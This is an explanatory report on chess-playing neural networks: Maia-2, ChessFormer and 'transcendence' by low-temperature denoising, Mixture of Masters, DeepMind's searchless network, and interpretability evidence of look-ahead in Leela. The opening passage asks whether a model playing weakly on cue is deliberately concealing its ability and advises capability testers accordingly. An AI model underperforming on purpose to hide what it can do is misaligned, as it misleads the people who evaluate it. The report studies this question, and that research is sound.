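Maia-2's weak play also does not show that it is trying to lose. A system with that aim would choose worse moves whenever it could, giving away pieces at every opportunity. Maia-2 predicts the same move for a beginner as for an expert in at least 78% of positions, and most of these are presumably ordinary moves that players of any strength would make.

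The same reasoning applies to Maia-2's good moves. Raising the rating changes which players' moves Maia-2 predicts. The network then wins more games because stronger players' moves win more often, not because it has gained a wish to win.

Despite their paper's title, Jiao and colleagues don't claim that Maia-2 deliberately conceals its ability. They also don't claim that language models work the same way. A chat model told to act like a novice receives no exact rating, and most subjects it might be asked about have no list of 172 checkable facts. The researchers advise people who test what an AI model can do to try several contexts and small interventions like these before concluding that it lacks an ability.

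Weak play can also come from a weak model. Maia 1100, one of the original nine networks, learned only from players of about that level, so its training did much less to encourage the knowledge needed to predict a 2000-rated player. Maia 1100 and Maia-2 given a rating of 1100 may blunder in the same position, and nobody could tell from the move alone which model could have found a better one.

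## ChessFormer: a model that beats the players it learned from

Maia-2 and Allie play better when given a higher rating, but only if their training data included games by players that good. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks only on games between fairly weak players, and two of them played better than anyone in those games. This seems to conflict with the view that such models imitate players, since a copy should be no better than the original, but whether it does depends on where the extra strength comes from.

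### Training on weak players

Zhang and colleagues named their models ChessFormer (unrelated to *Chessformer*, the 2026 design behind Maia-3). Each model has 50 million parameters and a setup close to that of Chess-GPT, whose code the researchers reused. The models read game records one character at a time and are given only the moves and the result, with no board, rules or player ratings. The games came from a collection of about a billion played on Lichess between January and October 2023. Each model trained only on games by players below a rating cap, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500 and appears in the model's name.

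The researchers rated the models by their results against Stockfish, which first needed ratings of its own. Stockfish played several hundred games on Lichess against three of the original Maia networks, which run there as bots with their own ratings. This put Stockfish's level 1 at 1552, level 3 at 1842 and level 5 at 2142, with errors of about 45 to 59 points. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and the 300 results gave it a Glicko-2 rating and a rating deviation. The interval of two deviations on either side of the rating should contain the true rating 95% of the time. A model that failed to write a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

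At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and ChessFormer 1300 reached about 1500. Both models exceeded their rating caps only at low temperatures. ChessFormer 1500 never exceeded its cap and played at about the level of the players it was trained on.

The result for ChessFormer 1000 is secure, because a gap of 450 points or more is far larger than the errors. ChessFormer 1300 beat its cap by only about 200 points. An error in Stockfish's ratings would shift all the models' ratings together. Frisoni and colleagues cite the Stockfish developers' estimate of 1468 for level 1, which is 84 points lower but on a different scale. The five-attempt rule probably lowered the low-temperature results, since a model near temperature zero almost always repeats the same illegal move.

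### Why sampling from the average can't beat the best player

Zhang and colleagues call their result transcendence and define it mathematically. Suppose that k players supply the training data, and that player i makes move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). Assume also that each player is equally likely to be the one who faces any given position. A model with unlimited data and no limits on what it can learn would then reproduce the average of the players:

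f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Let r(x, y) be the reward for making move y in position x, such as the chance of winning afterwards. Let R(f) be the average reward from choosing moves with the probabilities f, taken over a set of test positions. If f̂ stands for the trained model, transcendence means that

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

where the maximum runs over the players. The model has to score higher than the best of them. Scoring higher than the average player isn't enough.

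At temperature one this is impossible. Sampling a move from the average is the same as picking one of the k players at random and letting that player move. Reward is linear in the probabilities, meaning that each move contributes its reward multiplied by its probability, so the model's reward is the average of the players' rewards:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

If three players have average rewards of 50, 55 and 60, the model gets 55. More data can't raise the model's reward above 60, because an average can't be larger than the largest number in it.

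### Low temperature as a majority vote

Lowering the temperature changes this because the model no longer samples from the average. Suppose that three players face a position in which each finds the best move 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, each makes a blunder, and each has a different one. The average gives the best move 40% and each of the three blunders 20%. The temperature rule from the start of the report then gives:

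| Temperature | Best move | Each blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| Near zero | 100% | 0% |

Each of these players blunders more than half the time, but the model always plays the best move when its temperature is near zero. It picks the move that the players as a group choose most often, which is the best move because their blunders are spread across different moves.

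The gain requires both the averaging and the low temperature. Averaging alone leaves the chance of playing the best move at 40%. Lowering the temperature for a single player reduces that chance, because that player's favorite move is the blunder. The chance drops from 40% to 31% at a temperature of 0.5 and approaches zero as the temperature does.

Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, compare this to a beginner playing in front of an auditorium full of 1000-rated players. Before every move, they all shout suggestions, and the beginner plays the loudest one. Any one player may miss an attack on the queen, but most of them usually won't miss it at the same time, so the beginner plays better than any of them would alone.

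The paper's theory section writes temperature in an unusual way. It applies the exponential to the probabilities themselves:

exp(pᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/τ)

The usual rule for language models applies temperature to logits, which are the logarithms of the probabilities up to a constant. Taken literally, the paper's formula would give the best move only 33% at a temperature of 0.5. Even at temperature one, it would lower that move's probability from 40% to 29%. The proofs still hold because they concern only the limit as the temperature approaches zero, where both formulas select the most probable move. The experiments presumably used the usual rule, since the paper describes temperature one as the model's original distribution.

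The main theorem is that transcendence occurs at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if, always playing the most probable move scores higher than the best player. Whether this condition holds depends on how often the most popular move is a good one. Zhang and colleagues prove that it holds in two idealised cases.

In one case, the training games all come from a single player who knows the best move in every position but sometimes moves at random instead. The best move is still the most common one, so a model trained on these games and run at a low temperature plays perfectly, in effect by taking a majority vote among the player's many decisions.

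In the other case, each player is an expert in one type of position and moves at random in the rest. With ten such players and 30 legal moves, averaging their move probabilities gives the expert's choice 13% and every other move 3%. The best move is still the most popular, so a model that always picks the most popular move will play it.

The vote fails when players share a mistake, because low temperature makes common habits more consistent whether they are good or bad. If all three players in the example were prone to the same blunder, its average probability would be 60%. Near temperature zero, the model would make that blunder every time and play worse than any of them.

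ChessFormer writes moves one character at a time, picking the most popular character at each step, so it can miss the most popular move. Suppose 30% of players would choose e4, 25% Nf3 and 20% Nc3, and the rest would choose moves starting with other letters. The model writes N, which has 45% of the support, and then completes it as Nf3, although e4 was the most popular move.

Most positions after about move 15 have never occurred before, so the network has no recorded moves to count and has to estimate what players would do from games that were similar in some way. As evidence that it can, Zhang and colleagues plotted the network's activations in two dimensions, using a method that places similar activations close together. Positions with similar winning chances tended to form groups. This suggests that the network relates new positions to familiar ones, but the plot doesn't show that it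 uses these groups to choose moves.

### Where the extra strength comes from

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the low temperature helps with each move. They took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish level 1, making about 38 moves per game. In each position they drew 100 alternative moves from the same model at a temperature of 1, and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. They repeated the comparison for a temperature of 0.75.

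| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Model plays Stockfish's top choice | Model plays one of Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The lowest temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain exceeded 5 points in some positions, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from the shape of the distribution that relatively few positions account for much of the improvement. In one of their examples, White has pinned Black's rook to the queen, and every rook move but one loses heavy material. As the temperature falls, the model converges on the move that avoids that loss.

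Avoiding a few blunders can matter a great deal over a whole game. Suppose a game contains 30 positions where a blunder is possible, and a player avoids each blunder 90% of the time. This player gets through the game without a blunder only about 4% of the time. A model that always plays the most popular move avoids all 30 blunders if most players choose the same safe move in each of those positions.

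ChessFormer 1000 is still a weak player. Even at the lowest temperature, it plays Stockfish's top move less than a third of the time, and its chance of winning stays below 50%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested language models with up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved the answers. This supports the idea that low temperature removes errors outside chess too. They didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so the result doesn't establish a second case of transcendence.

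### Why did ChessFormer 1500 fail to improve?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of diversity in the training data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes scattered errors, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. If so, a vote among 1500-rated players would remove fewer scattered errors than one among 1000-rated players.

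To test this, they measured how much players disagree in the same position. Their measure is normalised entropy, which for a position with n legal moves is

−Σ f(y|x) log₂ f(y|x) / log₂ n

where the sum runs over the moves. It is 0 if everybody makes the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. If players split evenly between two of 32 legal moves, it is 0.2. Average entropy was highest in the games capped at 1000, lower in those capped at 1300 and lowest in those capped at 1500, as the explanation predicts.

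However, the researchers could calculate entropy only for positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. This left about 3,000 positions per cap, mainly from openings, endgames and the start of the middlegame. Most of the middlegame, where many games between weak players are decided, is missing. Stronger players also know more standard openings, which would lower the entropy of opening positions even if their later mistakes were just as varied.

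Entropy also doesn't show whether players' disagreement would make a vote more accurate. It is high when players split between several equally good moves, even though voting doesn't improve play there. Voting helps when players make different mistakes but agree on good moves. The researchers did control the diversity of errors directly in a small simulation without chess, in which five artificial experts labelled random data, each using a slightly wrong version of the same rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the experts' errors were varied and the temperature was low. This shows that diversity can have the proposed effect, but not that it explains the difference between the three chess models.

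A simpler explanation may be that networks trained in this way can't get much beyond 1500, whoever they learn from, which would explain why all three models ended up at around that level. Of the three, only ChessFormer 1000 and 1300 would then have had room to improve on their players. Such a ceiling is plausible because the network Karvonen trained on Stockfish's games remained far weaker than Stockfish.

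If there is a ceiling, model size alone doesn't set it. Frisoni and colleagues fine-tuned copies of all three ChessFormers and of Karvonen's network on grandmaster games. Among the ChessFormer copies, those from models with a higher cap were slightly stronger. The copies of Karvonen's network were clearly stronger than the ChessFormer copies, although all four networks have about 50 million parameters. Frisoni and colleagues credit the wider range of players in Karvonen's data. The amount of training could also explain the difference, since the ChessFormers trained on about 12.5 billion characters and Karvonen's network on about 60 billion.

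Training a larger ChessFormer 1500 for longer on the same games could distinguish between the explanations. If its rating rose well above 1500, its players' mistakes were varied enough for a vote to remove, and the original model was too weak or undertrained to benefit.

### The Maia bots on Lichess

Zhang and Malach got the idea for the ChessFormer experiments after noticing that maia1, one of the original Maia networks, consistently plays at about 1500 even though it learned only from players rated 1100 to 1199. This fits the Maia developers' statement, published by Lichess, that every Maia plays above its training range by averaging out individual mistakes.

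The bots' ratings support this for the weakest one, maia1, which is rated roughly 250 to 500 points above the players it learned from. On Lichess, its rating is 1432 in blitz, 1513 in rapid and 1582 in classical, going from the fastest games to the slowest. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) recorded a blitz rating of 1487, and *ChessArena* puts the bot at about 1600 on human chess sites.

The advantage shrinks for stronger bots and then reverses. The middle bot, maia5, learned from players rated 1500 to 1599 and has a rapid rating of 1662 on Lichess. The strongest, maia9, learned from players rated 1900 to 1999, but its rapid ratings on Lichess are only 1751 to 1761, and its blitz rating there is 1611, nearly 300 points below its training range. The developers' statement that every Maia plays above its range is wrong for maia9, at least by these ratings.

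As in the ChessFormers, imitating weak players produces a large gain, and imitating better ones produces little or none. Zhang and colleagues would say that better players' mistakes contain less noise to remove. Another likely reason is that strong players calculate variations that a network can't reproduce in a single pass over the position. Allie without search had the same problem against its strongest opponents.

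The ratings may exaggerate the pattern. Bots play whoever challenges them, so people can look for openings or tricks that work against a particular bot and use them repeatedly. This could lower maia9's rating in particular, because its challengers are probably better at finding its weaknesses.

Zhang and colleagues used the Maia bots to rate Stockfish, so errors in the bots' ratings would also affect ChessFormer's. If the bots were overrated by 100 points, Stockfish and the ChessFormers would be too. An error large enough to eliminate ChessFormer 1000's gain, about 450 points, is hard to believe, but about 200 points would be enough to eliminate ChessFormer 1300's.

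The Maia networks also show that human mistakes are partly predictable. CSSLab (2020), the research group that developed Maia, found that each network best predicts players near its own level. If weaker players differed from stronger ones only in making random blunders more often, a network couldn't learn what is special about 1100-rated play. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time.

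In those positions the most probable move is the blunder, so a network that plays its most probable move will blunder too. The developers give another example, in which the tempting but wrong move b6 remains the predicted choice until a level of about 1500. A vote among 1100-rated players can't correct a mistake that most of them would make. This helps explain why maia1 and ChessFormer 1000 reach about 1500 and not 2500.

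### Three ways to exceed one's sources

Majority voting is only one way for a model to outperform its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They tested each using a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that link pairs of entities, such as a person and a birthplace. The entities were fictional, so the language models couldn't have learned the facts beforehand. Simulated experts, each with both true and false beliefs, wrote the training text.

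Denoising is the removal of scattered errors. In this experiment, every expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on text by 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly near temperature zero. At temperature one, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Denoising works here because about 20 experts give the right answer about any given fact, while the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones. The experts' errors were independent by design. As Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, real people often share misconceptions, and then the most common answer may be wrong.

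Selection means relying on whoever knows most about the question at hand. It drops the assumption that every player is equally likely to face every position. For two players a and b, transcendence at temperature one then requires that

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where E is the average over the test positions, rₐ(x) is player a's expected reward in position x, and g(a|x) is the probability that a move recorded in position x comes from player a. In words, each player should tend to supply more of the data in the positions where that player is better.

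Suppose that one player is good at openings and the other at endgames, and that the test contains equal numbers of both. Each finds a good move 80% of the time in the favored phase and 40% of the time in the other, or 60% overall. If each supplies half of the data in both phases, the model also finds a good move 60% of the time. But if the endgame player steers games into endgames and supplies 75% of the moves there, and the opening player does the same for openings, the model's figure rises to

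0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

The model beats both players without lowering the temperature. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed that all players were equally likely in every position. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one player is better everywhere, the condition can still hold when that player supplies more data where the advantage is largest, but mixing in the weaker player's moves still lowers the reward.

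Abreu and colleagues confirmed that selection can work when experts write mostly about what they know. They divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how strictly the experts kept to their own areas. With enough experts who kept strictly to their areas, a model reached nearly perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

Real chess games probably allow some selection. Players who have studied an opening reach its positions more often, and a model that infers the players' strength from earlier moves, as Chess-GPT seems to, can give strong players more weight when those moves were good. So the proof that transcendence is impossible at temperature one doesn't strictly apply to ChessFormer. But selection can't have helped much, since the models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures.

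Generalization means answering a question that no single expert could answer. If one expert knows who taught a certain painter and another knows where that teacher was born, neither can say where the painter's teacher was born, but a model trained on text by both might. Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on single facts and on 80,000 examples of such two-step facts, each known to a single expert. It correctly answered 34% of new questions that required combining different experts' knowledge. Shortcuts based on which words tend to occur together would have achieved 20%.

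When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem into selection, because some expert knew the answer to each step. In chess, generalization would mean finding a strong move by combining ideas that no player in the data had combined. The ChessFormer experiments don't test for this, and denoising is enough to explain their results.

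### Mixture of Masters: choosing whom to imitate

A model can also have selection built into its design. Frisoni and colleagues took five of their copies of Karvonen's network, each fine-tuned on the games of one grandmaster, and combined them into a model called Mixture of Masters. At many points in the network, a small component called a router assigns a weight to each copy, and the model uses only the two with the highest weights. In the parts without a router, the model uses an average of the five copies' parameters. The router learns by predicting game records, so the training includes no reward for winning.

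Mixture of Masters scored 69.7% against Stockfish level 0, compared with 65.6% for the best single copy. It also beat versions of the same design whose copies had trained on random portions of the same grandmaster games. The two chosen copies held at least half of the router's weight in 99.9% of cases in the version based on individual grandmasters, compared with about 20% in the random versions. The copies based on individual grandmasters evidently differed in ways the router could use, and Frisoni and colleagues conclude that imitating distinct players produced the extra strength.

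Another result suggests that combining the copies helped mainly by preventing illegal moves, which lost the game at once, and much less by improving the choice among legal ones. When the researchers blocked illegal moves, Mixture of Masters lost its lead over the best of the five copies. It scored 78.1%, while the best copy scored 79.0% and the five averaged 77.1%.

Mixture of Masters also does not achieve transcendence as Zhang and colleagues define it, because it plays far worse than the elite grandmasters it imitates. Its score puts it only about 145 points above the weakest level of Stockfish, though it outperforms its component networks under the stricter rules.

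### Does beating one's teachers show a goal?

ChessFormer 1000 plays better than any of the people it learned from. One might argue that it couldn't do this by copying them, so it must be choosing moves because they win.

The example of the three players shows why this doesn't follow. The model in that example plays the most common move, whether that move is good or bad. It beats the players only because they choose the same good moves but make different mistakes. If the players had been trying to lose, and their mistakes had been scattered in the same way, the same procedure would have produced a model that loses more reliably than any of them. The players' goal shapes the data, and low temperature removes some of the errors they make in pursuing it.

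Zhang and colleagues take a similar position. They expected that people worried about superintelligence might cite their work, so they wrote that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. On their account, the players ChessFormer learned from could have found its individual moves, but none of them could have done so as consistently.

This reply convincingly explains how transcendence can happen, but it doesn't establish everything that happens inside the network. Most middlegame positions are new, so the network can't look up the popular move. To predict that most 1000-rated players would save an attacked queen, it probably has to detect the attack, and it might also do some calculation of its own. The ratings show that the extra strength doesn't require such calculation, but they don't rule it out.

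The effect of temperature isn't decisive either, because a system that pursued a win would also play better with less randomness in its choice of moves. The size of the improvement is more informative. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the paper that introduced Maia, notes that Leela can go from random moves to a rating of about 3000 by learning from 12 million of its own games, with winning as the reward. Each Maia learned from 12 million human games, using an adapted version of Leela's framework, and the three Maia bots on Lichess all have ratings below 1800. Leela also benefits from search, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is far larger than any improvement that denoising has produced.

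Positions in which most weak players make the same mistake would provide a more direct test. A model that pursues a win should avoid the mistake if it can recognize it, while a model that plays the popular move should make it, and more often as the temperature falls. The Maia networks for lower levels already predict the tempting wrong move in the position with b6. Zhang and colleagues recorded how much low temperature helped ChessFormer in each position, so the same data could show whether it made play worse in some positions, and whether those are the ones where the players it learned from tend to make the same mistake.

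## Two networks trained to find strong moves, and evidence that they look ahead

Maia-2, Chess-GPT and ChessFormer all learned to predict moves that people had played. Two stronger networks learned from something other than ordinary human game records. A DeepMind network with 270 million parameters learned from Stockfish's evaluations of positions, and the policy network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela) learned from games Leela played against itself. Both play very well without searching through possible continuations, and researchers have looked for signs that such networks do some of that search internally.

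### Learning values or copying moves

To train DeepMind's network, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and ignored the moves that the players had chosen. Instead, Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each legal move and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion valuations, which would have taken about 24 years without running Stockfish in parallel. A standard formula turned Stockfish's score c, in centipawns, into a chance of winning:

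100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

An advantage of one pawn therefore counts as a 59% chance, and an advantage of five pawns as 86%.

The researchers compared three things that a network could learn to predict from this data:

- With state values, the network receives a position and predicts the chance of winning for the player to move. To choose a move, a program tries every legal one and picks the one that leaves the opponent with the lowest chance.
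- With action values, the network receives a position and a move, and predicts the chance of winning after that move. The program picks the move with the highest prediction.
- With move copying, the network receives a position and predicts which move Stockfish rated best. The program plays the most probable one.

The comparison used three small networks of 9 million parameters each. The ratings below come from tournaments among them, with the copying network's rating set to zero.

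| Training target | Puzzles solved (same games) | Rating, trained on the same games | Rating, trained on the same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games provide about 30 times as many action values as state values. When each network trained on 40 million examples, the action-value network no longer outperformed the state-value network. The copying network was still about 250 points behind.

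*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* attributes this gap to lost information. If the best move gives a 62% chance of winning and the second-best 61%, the copying network learns only that the first move was right, and its training treats the second as no better than giving away the queen. The researchers expected training on Stockfish's preferences among all the moves to close most of the gap, but didn't test this.

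The comparison also gives the value networks an advantage during play. The copying network runs once per position, while the value networks run once for every legal move. The state-value network receives the position after each move, which amounts to a search one move deep. In DeepMind's main tournament, Leela's policy network reached 2292 by itself and 2418 when a program instead used Leela's value predictions to check every legal move. AlphaZero gained more than 200 points in the same way. Some of the benefit of learning values probably comes from this extra checking.

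### Grandmaster ratings without search

The full-size network, trained on action values, reached a blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against people on Lichess, higher than a typical grandmaster's rating there. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorization can't explain the result.

Against bots, the network's rating was only 2299, well below the 2713 that Stockfish reached with the settings used to produce the training data. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct reached 1755. The description "grandmaster level" therefore applies only to the network's games against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while bots play on, and that ratings against people and against bots may not be comparable. Chess masters who reviewed the games also found that most losses to bots came from a single tactical blunder, which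 a bot is more likely than a person to exploit.

The network sometimes failed to make progress in won positions. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and the researchers recorded every such case as a 100% chance of winning. The training data therefore doesn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. The network can play towards one mate on this turn and a different one on the next, until the game ends in a draw or it makes a mistake. To prevent this, when the network's top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among the five. The rating of 2895 so includes a little help from an engine that searches, but only in games that were already practically won.

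The network also receives only the current position, so it can't tell whether that position has occurred before. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, so the network could turn a win into a draw by repeating moves. The researchers made the program treat any move that would complete a third repetition as having a 50% chance of winning. This stops the network from completing the repetition itself, but it still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

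The program always picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, so the system as a whole roughly fits the working definition of pursuing a win. But the researchers wrote the rule for picking moves. The network's own task is to predict Stockfish's numbers, which include no reward for finishing the game.

In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) matched the strength of earlier grandmaster-level networks with a thirtieth of the computation by improving how the network represents the geometry of the board. A later Leela network of this type, the starting point for *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), solves 93.5% of a set of 10,000 puzzles without search.

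### Unusual positions and different rules

An engine that searches can handle an unfamiliar position by calculating the moves that could follow, while a network trained on examples may depend on the position resembling those in its training data. DeepMind's 9-million-parameter network was rated 2054 against bots in ordinary chess, but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, also called Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order.

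Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) studied this more closely in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's best move, after removing from the training data every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. On puzzles with such positions, the network made a legal move 99.6% of the time and solved 54.7%, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were still legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's choice. The network's knowledge of how pieces move carried over to new positions much better than its strategy did.

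The network did worse at Chess960 than at ordinary chess against Stockfish, but about equally well against people. In a tournament with weakened versions of Stockfish, it finished above Stockfish level 2 in ordinary chess but below level 1 in Chess960. On Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar openings and patterns, so shuffling the starting position handicaps both sides, whereas Stockfish calculates as usual.

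The network also played Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. It finished last, behind even the weakest engine. This result is poor evidence about whether the network pursues a win in ordinary chess, because its input didn't indicate that the goal had changed.

### Looking for future moves inside Leela

During self-play, Leela's search explores many continuations, with most visits going to promising moves, and its policy network learns to predict each move's share of the visits. The most studied version of this network has 109 million parameters and learned from searches by an earlier Leela network. A bot using a slightly smaller policy network, without any search, has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess.

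In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues investigated whether this network looks ahead, meaning that it represents moves later in a line of play and uses them to choose the current move. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check whether the square of a future move mattered before any piece had moved there.

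In one example, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives mate on h4. Counting each side's turn as one move, the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and looked for positions that were hard to solve by rules of thumb. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. They kept the rest only if Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

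For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change, such as an extra pawn. The change had to lower Leela's probability for the original solution to below 10% while barely affecting the weak network, so that the change would matter mainly for subtle tactical reasons. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed board, a method called activation patching. If the swap lowers the probability of the correct move, the network was using information stored on that square.

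They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Swapping the activations on the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Swapping those on the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. The changed square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's destination in the middle layers and the first move's destination in the late layers.

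Next they looked for the parts of the network that carry this information. Each attention head copies information between squares, using a 64 × 64 table of weights that determines how much each square receives from each of the others. Head 12 in layer 12 often copied information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting the weight for that pair of squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, while setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

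Other heads seem to work out what the third move would lead to. The researchers found 78 heads whose weights follow how a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles with further moves to come, they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking heads for the other pieces had little effect.

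Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's destination t₃ from the activations h and the first move's destination t₁:

P(t₃ = y) ∝ exp((U h_y)ᵀ (V h_t₁))

Here U and V are learned tables of weights, and the probe compares every square y with t₁. The full version also has a constant, which doesn't affect the comparison. The probe found the correct square in 92% of the test puzzles, but in only 15% when the researchers trained it on a network with random weights.

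The three kinds of evidence support one another, but only for selected positions. In 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the other puzzles, the effects were weaker, and the special weight in head 12 mattered no more than the rest of its table. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, and they don't describe its full procedure for looking ahead.

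### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the solver's third and fourth. Probes found the seventh move's square more often than in a random network, but their accuracy was low, and Cruz places the limit of the network's look-ahead near that move. The fifth move had a large effect when the opponent had just captured the piece that made the third move, but almost none when the fifth move captured the piece the opponent had just moved.

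Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two promising lines. Changing the board on squares relevant to one line often made the network switch to the other, so it seems to consider more than one. Considering several lines is closer to search than what the original result showed, but this test doesn't show that the network systematically compares the lines and picks the best.

### What a placebo can reveal

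If changing some activations changes the output, it doesn't follow that the network was using whatever the researcher believes those activations represent. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, whose placebo direction was mentioned in the discussion of Chess-GPT, tested this kind of inference on DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network. A linear probe was good at detecting pieces pinned to their own king, and shifting the activations along the direction for pins changed the network's valuations. By the usual standards, these results would suggest that the network uses information about pins to evaluate its moves.

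Two controls made that conclusion doubtful. The placebo was a direction for a broader fact, that a king stands in line with a bishop, rook or queen. This direction was nearly at right angles to the one for pins, yet a change of the same size along it had a larger effect. Changes along the pin direction often altered which range of winning chances the network gave the highest probability, but rarely the recommended move. The intervention also had its largest effect in different layers from those where the probe worked best.

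A similar problem arose with one attention head in Maia-3. Earlier interventions had suggested that the head detects knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. More careful tests in *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* showed that it mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

The evidence for look-ahead in Leela is stronger than the original evidence in either of these cases. Jenner and colleagues compared the future move's square with the most influential of the remaining squares, and one attention weight with thousands of others. But a square where a rook could give mate may matter because the network detects a weakness there, without having computed the line that leads to mate. A better control would be a square that is equally dangerous but plays no part in the solution.

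### Finding the win and playing something else

Even if Leela looks ahead and finds a forced win, it does not always play the winning move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to the activations after each layer, which gives the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. They found thousands of positions, which they call forgotten puzzles, where a middle layer ranked the right move first but the final output was a different move.

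They collected 8,648 such puzzles using filters like those of the earlier study. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. There was still evidence of look-ahead. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network's own value prediction was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

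Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play that dominates in the last layers. When they changed the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and random changes helped much less. However, the same change also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive, so a network pushed towards aggressive moves will find more of them whether or not an earlier layer had solved them. This probably explains some of the 71.7%.

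In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced a similar error in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They attributed the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defensive considerations around a pawn on g2. Across positions, they found that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel.

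These failures fit an imperfect imitator as well as an imperfect system that pursues a win. Leela is trained to predict the result of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. A perfect imitator of the search would therefore have played the winning move too. The failures do show that the network can find a win internally and still not play it.

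### Why a network that predicts moves might look ahead

Looking ahead helps a network predict any player who calculates. If a strong player gives up a knight because it leads to mate two turns later, the sacrifice is hard to predict without seeing the mate. Leela's policy network learned to predict the moves of a search that also examines replies before choosing a move. Its training therefore rewards computing future moves whenever that improves the prediction, even if the network has no goal of its own.

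The experiments are good evidence that Leela doesn't rely only on how the current position looks, at least in difficult tactical puzzles. They don't show whether it pursues a win, since a system that pursues a win and one that predicts strong players' moves well could both use the same calculation.

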